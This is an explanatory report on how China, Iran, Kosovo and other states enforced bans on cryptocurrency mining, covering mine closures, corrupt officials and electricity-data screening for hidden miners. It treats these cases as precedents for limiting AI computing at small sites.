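# State Bans on Cryptocurrency Mining as Precedents for Policing Distributed Compute

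## Cryptocurrency mining and the problem of limiting computing at small sites

Cryptocurrency mining means running computers to solve the numerical puzzles that secure a digital currency such as Bitcoin, in return for new coins. Miners need little besides computers, electricity and an internet connection, so they work in halls with tens of thousands of machines and also in factories, kitchens and bedrooms. Since 2021, the governments of China, Iran, Kosovo and a few other countries have banned or restricted mining. They then had to find the miners, many of whom ran small operations and had good reason to hide.

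Cryptocurrency mining is the largest recent case of states policing distributed compute, meaning computing power spread across many small sites instead of a few large ones. It is therefore the nearest thing to a test of whether a government could enforce a limit on AI computing in small, ordinary buildings. The test is imperfect because the bans had nothing to do with AI. Governments imposed them to save electricity, enforce financial policy or cut emissions.

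### How mining works

Bitcoin transactions are recorded in a public ledger, the blockchain, which grows one block of transactions at a time. Miners compete to add each block, with no bank choosing the winner. A miner attaches an arbitrary number to a proposed block and runs both through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the output falls below a target value, the miner adds the block and collects newly created coins plus the fees users paid on the transactions. If not, the miner changes the number and tries again. Since no method is faster than guessing, the chance of winning depends only on how many guesses a miner makes per second, known as the hash rate.

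Bitcoin's software resets the target every 2,016 blocks, about every two weeks, so that blocks keep arriving roughly ten minutes apart however many machines are running. The blog post *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026) shows a dip in difficulty in mid-2021, when China's crackdown took machines offline. Because these resets keep the supply of new coins almost constant, when one country closes its mines, miners abroad and those still hidden at home each get a larger share of the same reward.

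The same post puts the whole network at about 10^21 guesses per second. A recent machine, the S21 Pro from the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain, makes 234 trillion a second (234 TH/s), according to Bitmain's *S21 Pro Specification*. Working alone, its owner would wait about 80 years on average to win a block. Miners therefore join pools, which are services that combine many miners' work over the internet and share out the reward according to the guesses each has contributed. According to Bitmain's *S9 Server Installation Guide* (2017), joining one only requires typing the pool's web address, a worker name and a password into a settings page, which has room for two back-up pools. Pools make small-scale mining worthwhile because a machine in a kitchen earns about as much per guess as one in a warehouse.

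A mining machine, or rig, uses one of two kinds of chip. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is useful for little beyond one task, such as computing Bitcoin's hash function. A GPU (graphics processing unit) can run many kinds of parallel computation, including graphics and AI. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) explains that only ASICs can mine Bitcoin profitably, whereas Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was designed to be mined with GPUs. Ethereum stopped needing miners on 15 September 2022, when it moved to "proof of stake", which selects the people who check transactions according to the coins they pledge as collateral. Its network now uses only 7.87 GWh a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026). Some owners of the idle GPUs used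 them to mine smaller coins.

The difference in chips also affects enforcement. An inspector who finds a shelf of running ASICs can tell it is a mine, but a shelf of GPUs could be mining, rendering a film or running an AI model, so the inspector has to check the software.

Once a miner owns the rig, electricity is most of the remaining cost. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 49 firms with nearly half of Bitcoin's hash rate. Electricity made up more than 80% of their cash operating costs, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour. The report estimates that Bitcoin mining used electricity at a rate of 138 TWh a year as of mid-2024, about 0.54% of the world's consumption. The centre's preliminary figure for December 2025 is an annual rate of about 190 TWh, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps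 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

Miners go where power is cheap and switch off their machines when it costs more than the coins bring in. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) describes operators scaling back their machines after mining revenue per unit of hash rate fell to a record low. Subsidised or stolen power can keep inefficient machines profitable. A miner who pays nothing for electricity can still earn money from an S9, a 2017 machine that uses about six and a half times as much electricity per guess as an S21 Pro and is nearly worthless to anyone paying market prices. *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe* (Tully, 2022) reports that mining is especially strong in northern Kosovo, where many Serb residents do not recognise the state and refuse to pay for electricity.

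### Rigs, homes and AI chips in kilowatts

Rigs run day and night, so the simplest measure of a site is its constant power draw in kilowatts. The S9 draws about 1.2 to 1.3 kW for 12 to 13.5 TH/s. Its successor, the S19 Pro, draws 3.25 kW for 110 TH/s, according to Bitmain's *S19 Pro 110T*, and the S21 Pro draws 3.5 kW. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimates that an average American home uses 10,791 kWh a year, an average of 1.2 kW. Homes in most other countries use less.

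The usual yardstick for AI computing is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts other chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one H100. An H100 draws about 1 kW, including its share of the server's power. Cooling and other infrastructure add 20 to 50% at the large sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, so 1 to 1.2 kW is a fair range for a site with efficient cooling. Newer chips do more per watt, so the power needed per H100-equivalent will keep falling.

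An S9, an American home and an H100 thus use roughly the same amount of electricity, and an S19 Pro uses about three times as much.

| Constant draw | S19 Pro rigs | Average US homes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 3 | 8 | 8–10 |
| 100 kW | 30 | 80 | 80–100 |
| 1 MW | 300 | 800 | 800–1,000 |
| 10 MW | 3,000 | 8,000 | 8,000–10,000 |

Computing equipment that draws ten kilowatts can fit in a cupboard. Three S19 Pro miners weigh about 40 kg together and draw about as much power as one server with eight H100s. A home charger for an electric car draws a similar amount, but it stops when the car is full.

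*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the larger AI sites would look from outside, which depends on their cooling equipment. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. A 1 MW site needs air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. The equipment begins to look unusual only at 10 MW. A site of that capacity typically has an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, but its building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and very few American buildings of that size have a cooling tower.

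Bitcoin rigs work in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, as The Energy Mag's article notes, while AI servers generally need better cooling, faster networking and steadier power. A careless operator would therefore have more trouble running AI servers in a shed than mining Bitcoin there.

The largest sites are easy to find. EIA describes two mines on the site of a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas, that can each require up to 500 MW, and Epoch AI lists AI data centres above 1,000 MW. Smaller sites are harder to identify, and EIA cites the difficulty of picking out miners among millions of electricity customers as a main obstacle to measuring the industry.

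### The main restrictions

Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from four countries. China had the most mining to shut down, since it hosted more than half of the world's Bitcoin mining before its ban, according to George and colleagues. Malaysia is included because its authorities look for many of the same kinds of small sites, although the offence they pursue is electricity theft.

| Country | Date | Form | Stated reason |
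|---|---|---|---|
| China | May 2021; full ban in September 2021 | Nationwide ban | Financial risk, carbon emissions, electricity supply |
| Iran | May 2021, for four months; again from 28 December 2021 | Temporary bans | Blackouts and strain on the grid |
| Kosovo | 31 December 2021, taking effect in 2022 | Ban across the whole territory | Energy shortage |
| Malaysia | 2020s | Campaign against miners who steal electricity; no general ban on mining | Losses from power theft |

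Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia with about 250,000 people, had some 625 mining farms in 2020, many of them in kitchens and bedrooms. Tully writes that the farms raised electricity use by about 20%, and that the authorities banned mining at the end of that year and raided homes to enforce the ban. Kazakhstan instead rationed power to registered miners, and Iceland's national power company stopped accepting requests from new miners.

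How far the results of these bans apply to AI depends partly on the reasons for them shown in the table. A government that wants to prevent blackouts needs to reduce demand on the public grid, so its ban succeeds if a miner moves to a private generator, even though the computing continues. A Malaysian miner who starts paying the electricity bill is no longer stealing power. For an electricity ministry, a ban that removes nine-tenths of the load is a good result. For an authority that wanted to stop the computing itself, all three outcomes would be failures, possibly serious ones.

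### Why limits on AI may have to reach small sites

Training is the long computation that produces an AI model, and inference is every later run of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Most proposals to limit AI computing concentrate on large training clusters. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. They think verification is practical because frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, though they would also forbid unmonitored groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would affect inference too.

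Each year, better algorithms and data make it possible to train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in limits on computing and would restrict AI research because of it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that hardware progress lets smaller facilities do the same amount of computing, and that newer training methods need less bandwidth between chips, so a training run could be spread across several sites.

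An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at peak, and efficient training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would take about 80 chip-years. That is about a month on 1,000 chips, with chillers of the size a supermarket might use, or nine to ten months on 100 chips in a shipping container. Frontier training runs are far larger. Epoch AI projected that on current trends the largest run within two years could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. But if 10^24 operations were ever enough to train a dangerous model, a training site would be about as conspicuous as a mid-sized cryptocurrency mine.

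After that, limits on training would have little effect, because a trained model is a set of files that are easy to copy. The computing that runs the model would be the only thing left to limit.

In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators might use public sources to detect loss of control over AI, a cybersecurity director interviewed for the study put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen GPUs. The figure rises to 72 or more for "mixture of experts" designs, in which only some parts of a very large model work on any given input. The study presents this requirement as a chokepoint because few providers run frontier models and rising hardware prices should keep it that way. At H100 power levels, however, eight to sixteen GPUs draw 8 to 19 kW and 72 draw 72 to 86 kW, so the smaller set fits in a cupboard and the larger in a container. This is one person's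 estimate, and the concentration is real today, but it depends on who can afford the chips and who holds the model files, since neither the electricity nor the floor space needed requires a large building.

Inference can also be split across sites much as mining can. The chips in a conventional training run exchange data constantly, so they are usually kept together, but copies of a finished model can work independently, like the rigs in a mining pool. A thousand copies running on eight to sixteen GPUs each would need roughly 8 to 19 MW in a single hall, enough to require cooling towers. Spread across a thousand addresses, each copy would fit in a cupboard. An operator who needs all thousand copies could be caught at any of those addresses, and an authority could do a lot of good by finding half of them. But if a single copy is enough to do the harm, the authority has to find every one.

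## Writing the rule and closing the large mines

A government that wants to limit mining must first decide exactly what to forbid. That choice determines what an inspector who finds a rack of running machines has to prove.

### What the rule forbids

| Place | Form of the rule | What an inspector must prove |
|---|---|---|
| China | Ban on the activity | The machines are mining equipment and were producing coins |
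| Iran | Licence, with seasonal bans | Mining without a licence or, during a seasonal ban, any mining |
| Kosovo | Emergency ban across the territory | Any mining |
| Russia | Bans in particular regions | Mining, inside a banned region |
| British Columbia | No new grid connections for mining | The applicant for a connection intends to mine |

China's main text on mining is a September 2021 notice. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, it defines mining as using special "mining machines" to calculate and produce virtual currency. The definition suits ASICs but fits GPUs badly, because a graphics card is not obviously a special mining machine. A GPU owner who deletes the mining software before an inspection also leaves little evidence.

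Licensing helps inspectors by giving the authority a list of lawful mines and their addresses, which it can rule out when it looks for the others. The list matters less during Iran's seasonal bans, when running a rig is an offence anywhere. Under Kosovo's ban, inspectors never had to check for a licence, but a government that justifies a ban by an energy shortage may struggle to defend it once the shortage ends.

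Russia came close to a national ban. *Mining Bitcoin may soon be banned in Russia* (Pismennaya and Biryukov, 2022) reported that in January 2022 the country's central bank, with the support of the Federal Security Service, proposed outlawing the use and creation of all cryptocurrencies. Russia was then the world's third-largest mining country. It later banned mining only in particular regions. Proving that a site lies inside a banned region is easy, but a miner can make the same rig legal by moving it to a region without a ban, which relieves the grid in the banned region but doesn't stop the computing.

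British Columbia checks for mining when a project applies for power, instead of at the site. In October 2025 the Canadian province announced a permanent ban on new connections to the public utility's grid for cryptocurrency mining, according to Slashdot's *British Columbia to Permanently Ban New Crypto Mining Projects From Grid*. It also capped the power available to AI and other data centres, which have to compete for a share from January 2026. Because AI companies can bid for power but new mines can't get a connection, the utility has to tell planned mines from planned AI sites by their applications. The ban covers only new connections, so it does not stop a household from running three rigs on the connection it already has.

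A limit on AI could take any of these forms. The ban on large training runs that Scher and colleagues propose is a ban on an activity, and it would be hard to enforce. An inspector would have to show what the chips had computed and how much, probably from records the operator keeps. Their limit on unmonitored groups of chips works more like a licence. To enforce it, an inspector would only have to identify the chips, count them and check a register.

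### How China's ban came together

China's ban began as a provincial energy-saving measure. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, had proposed in April 2019 to list mining among the industries to be eliminated, but left it off the final list. On 25 February 2021, planners in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap coal power, published a draft that would ban new mines and close all existing ones by the end of April, according to Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining’s Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021). The region had to cut its energy use per unit of economic output by 3% that year, and the draft also restricted new coke, steel and ferroalloy plants.

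Caixin's report from the time contradicts George and colleagues' claim that this draft spared existing mines. So does China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021), which covers the final notice of 9 March.

Jiang Zhuoer, the founder of a mining pool, told Caixin that the closure would not matter much because experienced miners preferred Xinjiang, in the far west. Estimates for April 2020 support him, putting 35.8% of the world's Bitcoin hash rate in Xinjiang and 8.1% in Inner Mongolia. As long as only one region acted, its miners could move to another.

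That changed on 21 May 2021, when a financial stability committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Every province learned the direction of policy at the same time from the committee's statement, and the provinces then wrote the orders to close the mines.

Inner Mongolia again moved first, on 25 May, with eight measures that Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021) describes as a draft for public comment. Most of the proposed penalties targeted the businesses around the miner. Industrial parks, data centres and private power plants would face severe punishment for deliberately concealing mining or being slow to shut it down. Telecommunications and internet companies that mined would lose an operating licence, and cloud companies would lose their preferential treatment and their access to the regional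 power market. Feng reported that the draft even covered cybercafes. Miners could also go on a social-credit blacklist, which can stop a person from buying tickets for flights and high-speed trains, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China's Inner Mongolia Intensifies Crackdown on Cryptocurrency Miners*.

George and colleagues describe how the other three big mining provinces followed within four weeks. On 9 June officials in Xinjiang ordered mining at industrial plants to stop. On 12 June Yunnan's energy bureau said it would cut power to miners and shut down any firm that broke the new rules. On 18 June Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau told local electricity companies to find the mines on their lines and stop supplying them immediately. Chinese media reported that every mine in Sichuan lost power at midnight on Sunday 20 June, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin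 dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).

The national rule came only after most of the large mines had closed. The NDRC and ten other bodies signed a notice on 3 September 2021 and published it on 24 September. CoinDesk (2021) observed that the notice did not outlaw mining completely, since it prohibited new mines but gave existing ones time to exit. CoinDesk also read it as moving control of the crackdown from the provinces to the central government. Under the notice itself, the central government coordinates the work, each province answers for its results, and cities and counties carry out the closures.

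Such a notice ranks below statutes and regulations in Chinese law, and this one did not make mining a crime. It worked mainly by withdrawing what mines need.

### The levers

Cutting off electricity was the strongest of these measures. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the notice bars power companies from supplying miners. The authorities can cut the supply quickly, before they know who owns the machines or what the owner would say in court. But a utility can disconnect only the customers it has identified as miners, and it cannot disconnect a miner who takes off-grid power straight from a generator. Inner Mongolia tried to close that gap with penalties for private power plants.

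Refusing approvals stops new large mines from being built. Sichuan's order barred local authorities from approving new mining projects, and the September notice required power companies to examine new applications for supply. Officials also had to search the big-data parks and high-tech zones where mines had registered as data centres. These checks catch developers who need land, a substation and a permit, but they miss people who run rigs in a spare room, because those people never apply for anything.

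During the exit period, the notice raised the price of power for the mines that were still running. The national surcharge was 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about $46 per megawatt-hour, roughly the median price that the firms in the Cambridge survey paid for their electricity in total. Provinces could add more:

- Tianjin, a northern port city, charged an extra 0.5 yuan and sent the grid companies a list of miners to bill, Forkast reported.
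- Inner Mongolia charged an extra 1 yuan.
- Sichuan charged an extra 2 yuan, on top of ordinary commercial rates of 0.6 to 0.8 yuan.
- Guizhou, in the south-west, set a rate of 2 yuan and backdated it over the whole time a mine had been running, according to Forkast.

A surcharge on future use gives a hidden miner another reason to stay hidden. Backdating the surcharge turns it into a fine that grows with each day of concealment and makes it a more serious threat to small operators. Three S19 Pro rigs discovered in Guizhou after a year would have used about 85,000 kWh. The bill would be about 170,000 yuan ($26,000), less whatever the owner had already paid.

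Financial pressure worked more slowly. The NDRC asked local officials to call in loans to miners and end their tax breaks, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). Courts added pressure by refusing to enforce mining contracts. In one Beijing case, a company had paid to run its rigs in another firm's computing centre and sued for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income after repeated power cuts. The court dismissed the claim, holding that the contract was void because it offended public order. China's Supreme People's Court published the case in 2023 as a model for other judges. After such a ruling, a landlord who is paid to house someone else's rigs can break the agreement at little legal risk. Lawsuits also helped officials find mines. After another dispute, a Beijing court alerted the planners in Sichuan, who had the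 mines in question demolished.

In *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), an order on signing no-mining pledges, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told data centre operators to search their own sites and their customers' activity, stop any mining, and return a stamped pledge by 25 June 2022. The pledges went into the city's public credit records, and operators who broke them faced higher electricity prices and credit penalties. A government could ask AI data centres for a similar pledge about training runs. Shanghai still needs a way to detect false pledges, and it said it would keep monitoring for mining.

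### Why the large mines closed quickly

Sichuan's miners lost power about a month after the State Council committee's statement. George and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of Chinese Bitcoin mining was in four provinces: Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia. The exact shares are uncertain because the estimate relies on the internet addresses of miners in pools with only about a third of the world's hash rate, but officials in those four provinces could clearly reach most of the industry.

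Those officials also barely had to search for the mines. In August 2020, nine months before the national crackdown, Inner Mongolia's industry department had told the regional power company to stop giving discounts to 21 named Bitcoin farms, according to The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face* (2020). Bitmain and the state-owned China Telecom ran some of them. So the government already had a list of large mines, and the power company had them as customers. The paperwork from the cheap power contracts miners had sought made the mines easy to close once mining was no longer acceptable.

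Large AI data centres are at least as easy to find as large mines, since their owners negotiate power supplies years ahead and often announce the sites. A government could probably close them as fast as China closed its mines. China had less success with sites that never needed a special power contract.

The same orders could work less well, as in Sichuan. Its government took four weeks to follow the State Council committee, and George and colleagues suggest that miners may have expected lenient treatment because the province has so much hydropower. The delay mattered more because many miners moved with the seasons, and Sichuan's power cut came just as cheap summer hydropower was drawing them in. Sichuan and Yunnan together had 63% of China's hash rate in the wet summer months, against 30% in the dry winter.

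Sichuan also has many small dams, which could sell power directly to miners without the public grid's meters recording it. George and colleagues offer this as one possible reason Sichuan, alone among the four provinces, showed no fall in electricity use after the ban. Their evidence is anecdotal, and they cannot separate this effect from that of lax enforcement. Either explanation would worry an authority trying to limit AI, since a small hydropower station can run many servers.

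By November 2021, six months into the crackdown, the NDRC was announcing a further round. Its spokeswoman, Meng Wei, said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned entities that mined, according to Ouyang (2021), in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*.

### Officials who protected miners

China's ban relied on local officials, some of whom had reasons to keep the mines open. Mines brought investment and bought surplus power, and local governments had courted them with tax breaks and cheap electricity. The September notice tried to change the incentive by making the ban on new mines part of the central government's assessment of how well local governments were saving energy. Inner Mongolia went further in its draft, threatening to report officials to anti-corruption investigators if they helped miners.

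The best-documented case is Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in the south-eastern province of Jiangxi. From 2017 to 2021 he gave mining firms money, access to capital and help with electricity, in violation of national rules, according to the court statement quoted in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023). The mining used a tenth of the city's electricity. State television reported that Xiao had helped a company called Jiumu Group Genesis Technology pass itself off as a big-data and cloud-computing business, that he had promoted it as a model of the digital economy, and that he had told it to put on a performance when other officials came to inspect.

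The party's anti-corruption commission expelled Xiao in 2021. Wang reported in *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption* that he was the first official to lose party membership over corruption linked to mining. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for taking about 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes from various companies and individuals over 13 years. Headlines tied the life sentence to mining, but the charge that covered his help to miners was abuse of power, for which he received six years, according to China Daily.

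A load that large would have stood out in the utility's records, so better detection equipment would not have exposed the mine any sooner. The person who should have acted on the information was hiding it. The problem continued after Xiao's fall. In March 2022 the anti-corruption authorities warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine, as Forkast (2022) reported. A search in Jiangsu province had already traced about a fifth of suspect internet addresses to public institutions.

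A local leader who wanted to shelter forbidden AI work would have an easier job than Xiao did. Jiumu had to pretend to be a cloud-computing company, but an AI developer could actually be one, with the right servers and real customers to show visitors, and would need to lie only about what some of the chips were running.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Mining never disappeared from China. By late 2025 the country was back to about 14% of the world's Bitcoin hash rate, according to a Reuters report relayed by ForkLog. Some of the mining took place in remote parts of Xinjiang, where the authorities seem to have tolerated miners who kept quiet. Then some operators began showing off their sites on Chinese social media.

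In December 2025, inspectors moved in. Jack Jianping Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, posted that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had gone offline in China. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cites industry sources, one of them anonymous, who supported the claim, and estimates the lost load at 1.3 to 1.63 GW.

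Those numbers do not fit together well. Harper based the power estimate on S19 machines, but 400,000 S19 Pros produce only about 44 EH/s. For that many machines to reach 100 EH/s, they would have to be slightly faster on average than an S21 Pro.

Data from the mining pools point to a much smaller closure. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) shows the steepest falls in hash rate at two pools that mostly serve North America, where miners had switched off that same weekend because of a cold snap. Most pools recovered within days, but SpiderPool, which is of Chinese origin, stayed about 20 EH/s below its earlier level. TheEnergyMag treats that drop as the more realistic measure of what Xinjiang lost. It could be too low, since some miners may have switched off during the inspections and quietly come back. The hash rate of Litecoin, a smaller currency, also fell by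 about a fifth and stayed down.

Even 20 EH/s is a lot of computing for a province that had ordered its mines to close four and a half years earlier. It would take about 85,000 S21 Pros drawing 300 MW, or 180,000 S19 Pros drawing almost 600 MW. Even 300 MW would power at least 250,000 H100-equivalents. Concealment alone probably does not explain how so much mining survived. TheEnergyMag describes tolerance, and Harper writes that favouritism towards people close to the party allowed pockets of mining to continue.

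Caixin's *China reinforces crypto ban, maps rules for real-world asset tokens* (2026) reported that the central bank and seven other bodies issued a new notice on virtual currencies on 6 February 2026. According to the lawyers Liao, Xia and colleagues, existing mines remain subject to inspection and closure and new ones are prohibited, much as in 2021. Under the notice, the NDRC and the provinces must also restrict sales services for mining machines inside China, as CryptoSlate (2026) notes. This affects miners who need no permit, loan or special power contract, because even someone with three rigs at home has to buy them.

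## Finding hidden miners through electricity data

Miners who never applied for cheap power or a new connection still use a lot of electricity, including at hours when most people use little. This is true even of miners who bypass the meter and never get a bill.

### The shape of a mining load

Electricity use mostly follows people's habits. Homes use little at night and more in the evening, and shops use most of their electricity during opening hours. A mining rig earns money whenever it runs, so its owner has an incentive to keep it on all the time. The Next Web (2018) noted that Bitcoin miners differ in this way from cannabis growers, another group that steals power, because growers don't need their lights on day and night. Rigs add the same amount to every hour of a customer's load curve, which plots electricity use over time.

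Two ratios measure how flat a load curve is. The load factor is the average load divided by the peak load, so it is 100% if the load never changes. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the load divided by its average, which is zero for a constant load.

Suppose a home draws 0.6 kW for eight hours at night, 1 kW for eleven hours of the day and 2.6 kW for the five busiest hours. It averages 1.2 kW, the same as the average American home. Suppose also that a small shop draws 10 kW for the twelve hours it is open and 2 kW the rest of the time. Three S19 Pro mining rigs would add a constant 9.75 kW to the home's load.

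| | Average load | Peak load | Daily use | Load factor | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1.2 kW | 2.6 kW | 29 kWh | 46% | 0.62 |
| Shop | 6 kW | 10 kW | 144 kWh | 60% | 0.67 |
| Home with three rigs | 10.95 kW | 12.35 kW | 263 kWh | 89% | 0.07 |

The family with the rigs still cooks dinner at the same time, so the standard deviation of its load stays at 0.74 kW. But its average load rises ninefold to 10.95 kW, so its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) falls to 0.07. Even with a single S19 Pro, the home's coefficient would be 0.17, far below the shop's.

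Many lawful loads are also flat, such as cold stores, telephone exchanges and pumps that run all day. Amiri and Askari (2022), in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, worked with the power distribution company of Markazi, a province in central Iran. They report that Iranian power companies found many normal customers whose behaviour closely resembled that of customers with mining rigs. Shakoor (2024), in *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection*, says water pumps and electric heaters are commonly confused with miners.

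Some mines have an uneven load because their owners switch off when power gets too expensive, as *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (2026) confirms. These miners pay a power price that changes from hour to hour. Miners who pay a fixed household tariff or steal their power have no such reason to switch off, so hidden mines probably have a flatter load than lawful ones.

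### Screening customers' meters

The simplest way to find hidden miners is to search the power company's customer records for large, steady loads. *Mining behavior detection method based on electric power data and storage medium* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese patent application numbered CN115760400A, describes one way to do this. The method calculates each customer's average daily use over a number of days and keeps only the customers above a threshold set for mining. It then measures how much each remaining customer's use fluctuates over those days, and marks the customer as abnormal if the fluctuation is below a preset limit.

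That would still catch customers who aren't mining, such as the shop in the table, which uses exactly 144 kWh every day if it never closes for a holiday. The method therefore also looks at how customers divide their use among the peak, flat and valley (cheap off-peak) periods of a Chinese electricity tariff. A constant load uses electricity in proportion to the length of each period, so if the valley period covers eight hours of the night, a rig uses 33% of its electricity then. The home with three rigs uses 32%, the ordinary home 17% and the shop 11%.

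The patent application describes a design and doesn't show that any power company uses it. The design relies on ordinary billing data, and the main difficulty is choosing a threshold. A threshold of 200 kWh a day would catch the home with three rigs but miss the same home with two, which uses 185 kWh. A threshold of 100 kWh would catch a home with only one S19 Pro, which uses 107 kWh, but it would also flag the shop and many other small businesses, which the later steps would have to sort out.

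Shakoor describes another screen, which compares each customer's electricity use with the same period of the previous year. It works well on the easiest miners to find, beginners who run one machine at home on their own meter. A new fridge is unlikely to explain a jump from 29 to 107 kWh a day. The comparison is less useful for customers who have just moved in, because there is no earlier record for them. A new heat pump or electric car can also look like a mining rig until somebody checks the hourly curve.

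Smart meters make finer tests possible because they store readings every hour or more often. A monthly reading shows only how much electricity a customer used, not whether the load was flat or came in bursts. According to Shakoor, smart meter readings include voltage, power and the power factor, which measures how much of the current delivers useful power. Amiri and Askari's method first finds combinations of readings that occur often and separate known miners from other customers. It then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions used to classify each customer. Amiri and Askari found that the method classified customers more accurately than the systems the Markazi company was already using. Shakoor still lists a high rate of false alarms as the main problem with this kind of analysis, because pumps and heaters produce similar readings.

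None of these screens will find a miner whose electricity never passes through the meter.

### Measuring what a line loses

A miner who bypasses the meter vanishes from the customer records, but the power company still has to send the electricity down the line. It can compare what went in with what it billed:

loss = (energy in − energy billed) / energy in

Some electricity is unavoidably lost as heat in the wires. The remaining loss, called non-technical loss, is usually due to theft or a faulty meter.

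In 2018 a power company in Tianjin noticed sudden increases in electricity loss on one line, up to 28%. It investigated and found that somebody had short-circuited the junction box of a customer's meter. Police seized 600 Bitcoin mining machines and eight high-power fans, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tianjin police seize 600 bitcoin mining computers*. The police called the case the largest power theft in recent years, detained one person and put five more under investigation.

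The case suggests roughly how small a mine this test could find. If the machines were S9s, a common model at the time, they drew about 750 kW together, which fits the newspaper's estimate that such a mine's monthly bill would be hundreds of thousands of yuan. The line normally loses about 5% of its power, so if 750 kW pushed the loss to 28%, the line must have been carrying around 3 MW in total. Three S19 Pros running on stolen power on the same line would have added 0.3 percentage points to the loss, which nobody would notice.

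Unmetered miners are easier to detect when a utility measures smaller groups of customers. Shakoor describes placing a reference meter on the line that supplies a neighbourhood and comparing its reading each hour with the sum of the customers' smart meters. Suppose a transformer supplies 50 homes that together use an average of 60 kW. Three unmetered rigs would raise the supply to about 70 kW while the customers' meters still totalled 60 kW, leaving 14% of the electricity unaccounted for. On a whole feeder, it would take hundreds of rigs to produce the same share. The method requires every customer in the group to have a smart meter, and the meters' clocks must agree so that the readings cover the same hour.

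The timing of the gap is also a clue. Heating losses grow with the square of the current, so they are highest in the evening, when demand peaks. If the gap is just as large at four in the morning, something is probably drawing unmetered power around the clock.

A balance narrows the search to a group of customers but doesn't identify the culprit. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of data to do that. One part of the method looks for a customer whose metered use moves together with the unexplained loss. This can expose a tampered meter whose load curve looks normal in shape but understates use. The other part compares thousands of load curves and picks out those unlike the rest. The combination performed well on smart-meter data from Ireland. The paper deals with electricity theft in general, and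 the first part may work poorly on miners. If a miner takes all the rigs' power from a separate unmetered wire, the loss is constant, and nothing on that customer's meter rises or falls with it.

Line balances can reveal electricity theft, but not what the stolen power is used for. In September 2026, AI-assisted analysis of farmland in Kızıltepe, a district in south-eastern Turkey, led to 17 transformers supplying irrigation. Eleven were unregistered, and the other six were registered but supplying illegal power, according to Yeni Akit's *Kaçak elektrikle mücadelede dijital dönem! Yapay zeka tespit etti, dron yakaladı!* (2026). This was a success for the power company, but an authority looking for computers would have made 17 visits and found only water pumps.

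A miner who pays for every kilowatt-hour poses the opposite problem. That miner causes no unexplained loss, however many rigs are running, so the authority has to rely on customer screening. Together, customer screening and checks for unexplained losses cover all the electricity the public grid supplies, because a mine's electricity is either metered or missing from the balance. However, a mine may not stand out in the data from either test.

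### Checking a power plant's deliveries

Mines that buy power directly from a small hydropower station appear in neither set of records. Lin and colleagues test for them by comparing what a power plant generates with what it delivers to the grid. If both the difference and the plant's generation are abnormal, the method flags the customer linked to that plant.

Suppose a small dam generates 40 MWh in a day, uses 1 MWh for its own equipment and delivers 27 MWh. The missing 12 MWh averages 500 kW over 24 hours, enough to run about 150 S19 Pro mining machines. That power could also be supplying a nearby village or sawmill, but a village would use less at night and a sawmill less on Sundays, whereas miners usually run continuously.

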